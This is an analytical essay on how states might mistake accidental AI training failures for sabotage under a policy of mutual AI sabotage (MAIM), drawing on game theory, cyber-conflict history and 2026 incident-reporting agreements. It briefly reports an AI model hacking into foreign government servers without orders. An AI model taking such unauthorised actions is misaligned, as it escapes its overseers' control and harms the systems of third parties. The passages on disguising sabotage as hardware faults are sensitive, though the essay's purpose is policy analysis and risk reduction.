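The table assumes that every blow does the same damage. If each retaliation does 25% more damage than the one before and both sides leave one blow in three unanswered, the average total damage is four times that of the first retaliation instead of twice. If each does 50% more, the average has no upper limit, although the average number of retaliations is still two. Most quarrels stay short, but the rare long ones become ruinous. To avoid this, a state has to limit the size of its retaliations as well as sometimes choosing not to retaliate.

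*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) used tournaments, simulations and mathematical analysis to compare three ways of dealing with such errors. Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes lets an attack go unanswered, did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat, which does not strike back when its own mistaken attack is punished, restored cooperation even faster against players that had adapted, without inviting exploitation. The third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move whenever the last round went badly, did not do well consistently across different opponents.

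Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a decision, as when a player means to cooperate but attacks. Contrition works because the offender knows it made the error. It would be this kind of error if spies crashed a training run while copying the model, or if an AI system broke into foreign computers without orders. The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) describes how, on the second day of President Xi's visit to Washington in September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. If an American model did the same to a Chinese training cluster, Washington could admit it and accept a limited response.

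False alarms are harder to repair through contrition, because the accused state has nothing to regret and the accuser doesn't know that its accusation is wrong. A can show contrition only after it discovers the bad chips, and it would then have to confess to a secret attack that B may not yet have traced.

### Punishing a rival known to be innocent

A false alarm can happen without anyone misjudging the evidence. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) modelled a cartel whose members agree to keep output low so that prices stay high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so a drop in price could mean either that somebody has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore all raise output for a fixed period whenever the price falls below a certain level, then return to the agreement.

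In the model's equilibrium, nobody cheats, and every firm knows it. Weak demand causes every price war. The firms have to fight these wars anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they didn't respond to low prices.

Two states could follow the same logic by promising not to sabotage each other and retaliating for a fixed time after any suspicious failure. If the threat deterred all sabotage, every retaliation would hit an innocent state, and both governments could know this without being able to stop. The harm would be great if ordinary failures often looked suspicious. In the earlier example, 60% of unsabotaged runs showed an unexplained anomaly, so a state that punished every anomaly would punish its innocent rival after most runs.

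The cartel's members all see the same price, so they know when a price war has begun, why, and when it will end. States would also lack this shared information, because only the owner of a training run sees it fail. If the owner retaliated, the rival would not have seen what triggered the punishment and would have no reason to think it temporary.

### Why a spiral can end by itself

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014) point out in *Cycles of Conflict* that the spiral model explains how conflicts start but not why most of them stop. Their model has two groups, each either normal or permanently aggressive. A normal group prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. The groups take turns acting, and each sees only one sign of what the other last did. Occasionally a peaceful act looks hostile. A normal group that sees hostility responds with hostility, and the other group responds in kind,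 so a single misreading can start a spiral.

The groups don't know how the fighting began, but they can work out how likely it is to have begun by mistake. Let *a* be the prior probability that the other group is aggressive, and *e* the chance of a misreading in each period. A group that sees hostility in period *t* should put the probability that the other is aggressive at

*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − (1 − *e*)ᵗ)]

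The last term, 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵗ, is the chance that somebody has misread something by period *t*, and it grows with time. If *a* is 10% and *e* is 5%, hostility in the first period raises the probability that the opponent is aggressive to 69%. Hostility in the fifth period raises it to only 33%, and in the twentieth, to 15%. If a group is willing to risk a peaceful move once this probability falls to 25%, it will make one in the eighth period. If the other side is normal too, peace returns and lasts until the next misreading.

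Spirals last longer when mistakes are rarer. If *e* is 1% instead of 5%, the first hostile sign raises the probability to 92%, and it takes 41 periods to fall to 25%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that even as misreadings become extremely rare, the share of time that two normal groups lose to conflict does not shrink to zero unless their initial fear of each other shrinks as well. A developer that improved its diagnostics would raise fewer false alarms, but officials would find each remaining one more convincing and might take longer to doubt it.

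These spirals depend on ignorance about the past. A group that learned its own side had started the fighting would realise that the other's hostility proved nothing, and would make peace. Covert retaliation for an unannounced failure creates this ignorance. A knows its run failed first but wrongly blames B, which knows it is innocent but has never heard of the failed run. If they compared what they knew, they might discover the mistake.

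The model may be too optimistic about an AI race for two reasons. It has no final period and no winner, whereas a race might end long before the two sides have had time to doubt their suspicions. It also assumes that normal states prefer peace if the other side is peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if each encounter were a prisoner's dilemma, the players in their model would never cooperate.

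In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) illustrate how supporters of an AI race see it. A state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so racing looks better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing is more dangerous, and winning less decisive, than its supporters believe. A spiral is therefore more likely to stop if leaders also doubt how much the winner would gain.

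### How states have responded to cyberattacks

The historical record gives less reason to expect spirals than the theory does. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict, and that the incidents were mostly minor. They concluded that states were showing restraint.

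Public opinion may help to explain this. In survey experiments that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider report in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the damage was the same.

Iran had a stronger case for retaliation than most victims, yet its known response to the Stuxnet worm was limited. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks between late 2011 and mid-2013 that overloaded the websites of dozens of financial companies. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. These attacks were expensive but killed nobody, and the United States did not respond with military force. Israel also accused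 Iran of bomb attacks on Israeli diplomats in 2012, but those followed the assassination of several Iranian nuclear scientists, so it is hard to count them as a response to Stuxnet.

Mistaken accusations have also ended peacefully. The United States did not strike Iraq over the 1998 intrusions or Russia over the broken water pump in Illinois. In both cases, investigators cleared the suspected country before anyone retaliated.

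Even games about AI offer some evidence of restraint. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes tabletop exercises in which people play the governments of the United States and China. The players often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and the result was usually stable, with both projects continuing more slowly. The analyst acknowledges that the sample is small. The essay doesn't mention any accidental failures in these games, so they may not have tested how players react to one.

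All this evidence has gaps. Valeriano and Maness could count only operations that became public. Kreps and Schneider surveyed ordinary citizens, who do not decide on retaliation. There are also exceptions. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using, though the two sides were already exchanging fire. Jervis adds in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence in the Cyber Era* that states have no shared understanding of what counts as escalation in cyberspace. A government could therefore cross a rival's limit while believing it was being restrained.

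### Whether restraint would survive higher stakes

Most past cyberattacks stole information or interrupted services that the victim could restore, and nobody thought they would decide which country dominated the world. In a race for superintelligence, officials might think an attack could decide that. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. When officials think that ignoring an attack could be fatal, they need less evidence to act, as the earlier threshold calculation showed.

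Iran's response is the best evidence that countries can show restraint when the stakes are high, because its leaders cared a great deal about uranium enrichment. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and could replace its broken centrifuges. China and the United States are more evenly matched, and neither could make up for a lost year if the other finished first. Both also have nuclear weapons, which gives each a strong reason to keep any retaliation small. MIRI's analyst thinks the deep uncertainty about AI could push leaders either towards caution or towards assuming the worst.

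Evidence from cyber conflict suggests that the first exchanges after a false alarm would stay limited, but it is a poor guide to what a government would do if it believed it was about to permanently lose the AI race.

A leading state could try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts a game in which a defender signals that it will fight if challenged. In the new version, the state that may soon gain a decisive advantage signals that it would not use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty, hoping to keep the rival from attacking first. After a suspicious failure, however, signaling restraint conflicts with signaling a willingness to fight. If the leading state does nothing, a frightened rival may feel reassured, but an aggressive one may conclude that sabotage is safe.

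### The dispute over MAIM

Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction have mostly asked whether threats of sabotage would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Some of their arguments also concern the danger of mistaking an accident for sabotage.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A government under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming and knows who launched them, so it can retaliate against the right country. In an AI conflict, the attacker could pose as another country, or the attack might come from a swarm of autonomous systems with no clear operator. Wildeford and Delaney acknowledge that nuclear deterrence also carries some risk that a misread signal will start a war.

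They also point out that the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They consider an alternative to MAIM in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, strengthens its defences and hides the state of its AI projects. They call this risky, and it would be especially so after an accident, because a false alarm would trigger massive retaliation and China would know too little about American projects to recognise the mistake.

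Jason Ross Arnold considers an earlier judgement, whether a rival is close to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines that American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The Americans sabotage it, and China retaliates. They could also make the opposite mistake and miss a new model design that gives China a decisive lead. Arnold notes that counting chips and datacentres did not prepare American policymakers for the January 2025 release of DeepSeek's R1 model, which its developers credited to better algorithms.

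Fear of being misjudged could be enough to start a conflict. A state that expects to be attacked as soon as it seems close to superintelligence has a reason to attack its rival first, and the rival can reason the same way. Arnold also warns that spying on a rival's progress could itself raise tensions, since the same access lets a spy steal secrets.

His argument adds another way for the spiral to start, one that better forensic work could not prevent. If A sabotages B because it has overestimated B's progress, B's investigators may correctly identify A as the attacker and still see no reason for the attack. A failed run could even cause A's overestimate, because a cluster that has stopped after a breakdown might look from outside like one that has finished training its model.

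MIRI's analyst thinks fully automated AI research, the line suggested in the MAIM proposal, would be too hard to monitor. Developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and foreign governments know even less. The analyst would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large datacentres, which rivals could realistically monitor. Under MAIM as proposed, sabotage would only delay a project, because engineers watch training closely and can go back to an earlier checkpoint. A state that wanted to hold back a determined rival would therefore have to attack repeatedly or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Repeated attacks would give both sides more failures to interpret, and wider threats would make each misinterpretation more dangerous.

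Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence itself, because rivals would fear each other, misjudge each other's progress and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. MAIM would add discussions about which projects are unacceptable, a known order of escalating measures, and inspections. They also expect the most dangerous stage, in which AI systems design their successors, to last months or years, which would leave time to check alarming reports.

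This is a good answer to Arnold, because the errors Arnold describes could occur in any race where states watch each other. It is less convincing about failed training runs. An announced policy of sabotage makes failed runs look more suspicious, as the earlier calculation with two priors showed, and an agreed order of escalation would not help a state tell whether it had been attacked. Inspections might help, but states could in principle agree to them without threatening sabotage.

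Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. MIRI's analyst finds this argument circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage if others crossed a line, but could not monitor that line until the threat had led them to accept inspections. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the threat could make accidents easier to recognise, but only once inspections had begun.

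## What could reduce both errors

A developer can take some precautions in its own cluster without any agreement with a rival. Other precautions depend on governments telling each other about accidents, limiting sabotage or letting outsiders investigate.

### Inside the laboratory

Engineers often destroy evidence when they restart a job. To avoid this, they can replace the failing server with a spare and copy the failing server's memory and disks before anyone reboots it. They can also continuously send login records and file hashes to a separate store that even the cluster's administrators cannot edit, so an intruder with a stolen password cannot erase them. Preserving evidence reduces both errors, since a copied disk may show that a driver was altered or that it was the publisher's original.

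Preserving evidence costs much less than stopping the cluster. With 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers and Meta's rate of about 29 interruptions a day, setting aside one server for two days after each interruption would keep about 58 out of use at any time. At $2 per GPU per hour, that would cost about $22,000 a day, while stopping the whole cluster would cost $4.8 million a day. Setting one server aside preserves a copy of the suspect program even if it runs on every machine, but does not make it safer to restart the others. Managers racing competitors may object to even short delays, and lawyers may not want to keep records that a court could demand. The copied memory would also contain parts of the model, so it would need strong protection against theft.

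A record of normal failure rates mainly prevents false alarms. It has to begin before relations with the rival turn bad, list failures by cause, and note when engineers add a health check, because each new check finds more faults. It can also reveal sabotage that makes one kind of failure more common, unless the sabotage was already under way when the record began. The developer could send an auditor a hash of each month's record, so that in a later dispute the auditor could confirm to outsiders that nobody had rewritten the figures. The developer wouldn't have to publish the figures, which many companies would rather keep private because the figures show customers and competitors how reliable their machines are.

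Reserve capacity helps against both errors because it gives investigators time. For a developer with 100,000 GPUs, keeping another 2,000 in reserve for seven weeks would cost about $4.7 million, roughly as much as stopping the whole cluster for one day. Engineers could use the reserve for a deterministic re-run of the steps where the trouble began. It would run at about a fiftieth of the normal speed, so a hundred steps that took 33 minutes on the full cluster would take about 28 hours. The developer's researchers would probably resist, since they would rather use those GPUs to train models.

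The engineers who diagnose a failure should also work separately from the officials who may accuse someone. Before hearing any intelligence about the rival, the engineers would write down how likely their findings would be if the failure were an accident, and how likely if it were an attack. Officials would then combine these estimates with their prior belief about whether sabotage was likely, which would no longer influence the findings.

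Forensic scientists have a similar problem. In 2006, Itiel Dror and two colleagues gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match years earlier. The researchers told them these were the prints the FBI had mistakenly matched when it linked an Oregon lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still saw a match. Five people are a small sample, but the experiment shows that context can change an expert's reading of the same evidence.

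A drawback of this separation is that engineers who haven't seen the intelligence may not know which malware to look for. They could see the intelligence after recording their first opinion, and then explain in writing any changes to that opinion. Intelligence agencies might dislike the delay, and ministers might prefer one confident answer to two separate estimates.

American air accident investigators have worked alongside the police in this way. When TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people, the FBI looked for a bomb or a missile while the National Transportation Safety Board considered all possible causes. After sixteen months, the FBI had found no evidence of a crime. In 2000, the board concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit. The United States did not attack anyone over the explosion. However, the two agencies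 quarrelled over access to witnesses, and an AI developer would struggle to wait four years for an answer.

### Telling the other side about an accident

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. They also promised to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if those signs could lead to war. The promise about interference is the closest precedent for a suspicious training failure, because it required a government to speak to its rival before it knew whether the rival was responsible.

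Under a similar agreement on AI, country A in the earlier example would have told country B that its run had failed before deciding on a cause. B would then have understood why A later attacked. B's engineers might even have found the same defect in chips from the same supplier. Such notice mainly limits the harm from false alarms. It does little to uncover a missed attack, because a guilty state would deny responsibility. The guilty state would also learn from the notice that its sabotage had worked.

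Developers would resist reporting failed runs because they would be telling a competitor that they had fallen behind. A government may also see less need to report a failed run than a nuclear accident, since nobody outside the project may ever learn of the failed run.

Governments have a mixed record of telling other countries about nuclear accidents. When an explosion crippled the Soviet missile submarine K-219 near Bermuda in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev promptly told President Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. Six months earlier, the Soviet Union had kept quiet about the Chernobyl reactor accident until Swedish monitors detected the radiation. A notice can also fail to reach the people who need it. Norway told Russia about a scientific rocket launch in 1995, but the message did not get to the radar operators, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin's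 nuclear briefcase was activated before the Russians saw that the rocket was heading away from them.

### Hotlines and the UN directory

Hotlines help with false alarms if officials use them before retaliating. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to exchange messages about cyber incidents through the centres they already used for nuclear notifications, and to set up a direct telephone line between senior officials. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centres' channel to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The United States had already attributed the operation to Russia, so the warning did not test whether the channel could clear up an accident.

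A hotline also helps only if officials are willing to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A hotline costs little, but officials may fear that answering will look like an admission, or that asking a question will reveal how much they know.

The United Nations opened a wider directory of contact points in May 2024. Governments name a diplomat and a technical specialist whom others can reach after a serious cyber incident, and the UN regularly checks that they respond. More than a hundred states have joined. The directory would help a victim whose evidence pointed to a country with which it had no hotline, as when the teenagers in the Solar Sunrise case routed their intrusions through Abu Dhabi. No government appears to have publicly credited it with preventing a wrongful accusation.

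The UN also has a norm on attribution. In 2015 a group of government experts, among them Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that states should consider all relevant information after a cyber incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the scale of the damage. The General Assembly then called on all states to follow the group's report. Officials who followed this norm would have to look at failure records as well as intelligence about a rival, which could prevent both errors.

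The norm is voluntary, however, and sets no standard of proof. A government can comply and still keep its evidence secret. The instruction to consider the wider context can even encourage the mistake in Solar Sunrise, when tension with Iraq made Iraq look guilty. The experts also agreed that states should substantiate their accusations. China and Russia often demand evidence when others accuse them, while the United States and its allies have resisted any duty to disclose it, partly to protect their sources.

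### Giving up covert sabotage, or admitting it

States could promise not to secretly sabotage AI projects. If the promise lowered a government's prior probability of sabotage from 30% to 6%, the government would put the probability at 9% instead of 39% after the unexplained anomaly discussed earlier. It would raise fewer false alarms, and if states kept the promise, it would also have fewer attacks to miss. But a government that trusted a dishonest promise would be more likely to mistake a real attack for an accident.

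A promise not to sabotage training runs would have a partial precedent in the 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions in the following year, though analysts disagreed about how much of the decline the agreement caused. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Sabotage would probably be harder to detect than theft, because stolen files may turn up elsewhere, while a sabotaged training run might look exactly like one with a chip fault. Cyber commands and supporters of MAIM would also resist giving up the option of sabotage.

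A less demanding rule would allow sabotage but require the attacker to admit it. The victim could not mistake an admitted attack for a fault, so it would look for the intruder instead of abandoning a good training method. If attackers reliably followed the rule, an unclaimed failure would be much more likely to be an accident. Admitting the attack would also let the attacker use it as a warning.

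One objection is that admitting an attack makes retaliation more likely. A leader can ignore secret damage, but may look weak for ignoring it once the attacker has publicly claimed responsibility. Israel officially kept silent after it bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, partly so that President Assad would not feel forced to respond. He did not retaliate, and Israel admitted the strike only in 2018. An admission also shows the victim that its defences failed, and exposes the attacker to legal claims.

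The attacker could admit the act privately, which would spare the victim some of the humiliation. The victim would still need evidence that the attacker was not taking credit for an accident. In principle, the attacker could send the victim a hash of a message before the operation and reveal the message afterwards. If the message matched the hash and accurately described the tampering, the attacker must have known about the tampering in advance. To avoid giving a warning, the attacker could send a hash every month, whether or not it planned anything. No state is known to have used such a scheme. The revealed message would also show the victim's engineers how to prevent the next attack.

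Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches in their MAIM proposal, which would let states disable AI projects together. Everyone would know that a shutdown through such a switch was deliberate. But each state would have to give its rivals some power to stop its most valuable project, and would worry that a rival might use the switch to get ahead or that hackers might trigger it. A joint switch also wouldn't show who had caused any other failure.

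Barnett and Scher go further and propose building the means to monitor and halt dangerous AI development everywhere. They rate the risk of war as high if countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, and low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and they acknowledge that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay the benefits of AI. A halt would remove most of the motive for sabotage, but governments that expect to win the race would be the hardest to persuade.

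### What inspectors could see

Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections to distinguish dangerous AI projects from ordinary services, so that a state does not sabotage the wrong datacentre. They compare these inspections to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether a facility was building a forbidden model, though they call this idea speculative. Human inspectors would be more likely to learn or leak secrets.

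Such a report could prevent sabotage based on a false rumour about a rival's progress, but it would not explain a failed run. To explain one, inspectors would need the failure records, the suspect servers and the software that ran on them. An AI inspector might compare the files with trusted copies and reveal only whether they matched. The rival would have to trust both the inspector and the copies, and the owner would have to let a foreign-approved program examine its most secret code.

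The owner would mainly object that transparency shows a rival what to attack. An inspector who learned the cluster's layout, software versions and usual failure rate would know where to tamper and how much damage would look normal. Iran made a similar complaint in 2012, when the head of its atomic energy organisation said that explosives had cut power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant and that IAEA inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next morning. He suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the agency. He offered no proof, but his accusation shows that inspections can create suspicion after a failure.

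A datacentre can be hard to sabotage secretly and still be vulnerable to an open attack, so better security need not remove the vulnerability that supporters of MAIM want rivals to keep. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings against fortifying datacentres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Under such an understanding, inspectors could confirm a datacentre's location and purpose while the developer kept its software well protected. That protection would make hidden tampering harder and an unexplained failure less suspicious.

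### Why there is no international investigator

An independent body could examine a failed training run and say whether someone sabotaged it, and if so, who. It could correct a false alarm or find an attack that the victim's own engineers had missed. It might also convince third countries that would not believe either rival.

There have been several proposals for such a body in cyber conflict. In 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for an independent organisation that could investigate attacks and publish evidence of state involvement, much as the IAEA does for nuclear programmes. In *Stateless Attribution*, published the same year, John Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation proposed a consortium of technical experts and academics that would exclude governments, so that no state could control its findings.

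An outside investigative body would be more independent without governments, but it would lose access to their intercepted messages and human sources. If governments took part, the members would include the rivals whose behaviour is in dispute. Intelligence agencies do not want to show their sources to foreigners, and governments want to decide for themselves when to accuse somebody. An official who had found sabotage but wanted to avoid a crisis would not want an outside body to announce it. AI developers would also object, because the investigators would need access to their code and machines.

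Chemical weapons investigations show what can happen when such a body does have authority. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint team with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of the team's mandate, and it closed. The next year, over Russia's opposition, the OPCW's members gave the organisation its own power to identify attackers. That worked because most states already belonged to a treaty banning chemical weapons, but no comparable treaty bans the sabotage of AI projects.

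Even a careful international investigation may not persuade the accused state's allies. After the South Korean warship Cheonan sank in 2010, killing 46 sailors, a team with experts from several countries blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied it and China did not accept the finding. The Security Council condemned the attack but did not say who had carried it out.

A more modest body could determine only whether a failure was an accident, leaving aside the harder question of who was responsible for any sabotage. It would need less access to secret intelligence and would not have to accuse anyone. With the preserved servers and a trustworthy record of earlier failures, it could prevent some false alarms.

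### What the 2026 commitments cover

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of safeguards: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls are meant to detect dangerous abilities and stop models from hacking other systems. The article mentions no duty to report incidents to the government, other companies or foreign states.

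The companies have since accepted a 31 December deadline for hiring the auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The new standards could require auditors to keep hashes of failure records, or to check that engineers preserve evidence before a restart. But the accord is about dangers from the models, and nothing announced so far suggests that it will cover sabotage of their training.

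In the Paris Call of 9 November, published by the Government of the Netherlands as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They also recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of promptly sharing information about serious cyber and AI control incidents, whether between companies, between governments, or between companies and governments. Confirmed sabotage would probably count as a serious cyber incident. An unexplained training failure might not, although the text also mentions "other material precursor signals of serious harm".

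The wording creates few firm duties. It sets no deadline for reporting an incident and commits signatories only to exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists six governments and ten companies, and notes that others can still join. Neither list includes the United States or China, the two countries most likely to suspect each other.

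During President Xi's state visit in September, Washington and Beijing announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". Economic officials meeting in New York before the summit had discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

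The channel was still unfinished in November. On the 11th, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the dialogue was under way. The next day, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the two governments were developing the channel for serious incidents involving each country's models, and that they also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

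That description clearly fits a Chinese or American model that breaks into the other country's computers. It is less clear whether it fits a training run that fails before there is a finished model, or a government that wants to ask about suspected sabotage. The two sides could settle this by listing such failures among the reasons to call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Regular conversations about minor incidents would give officials some practice in judging each other's explanations. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. A government might therefore raise a suspicious failure through the armed forces if the AI channel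 did not cover it.
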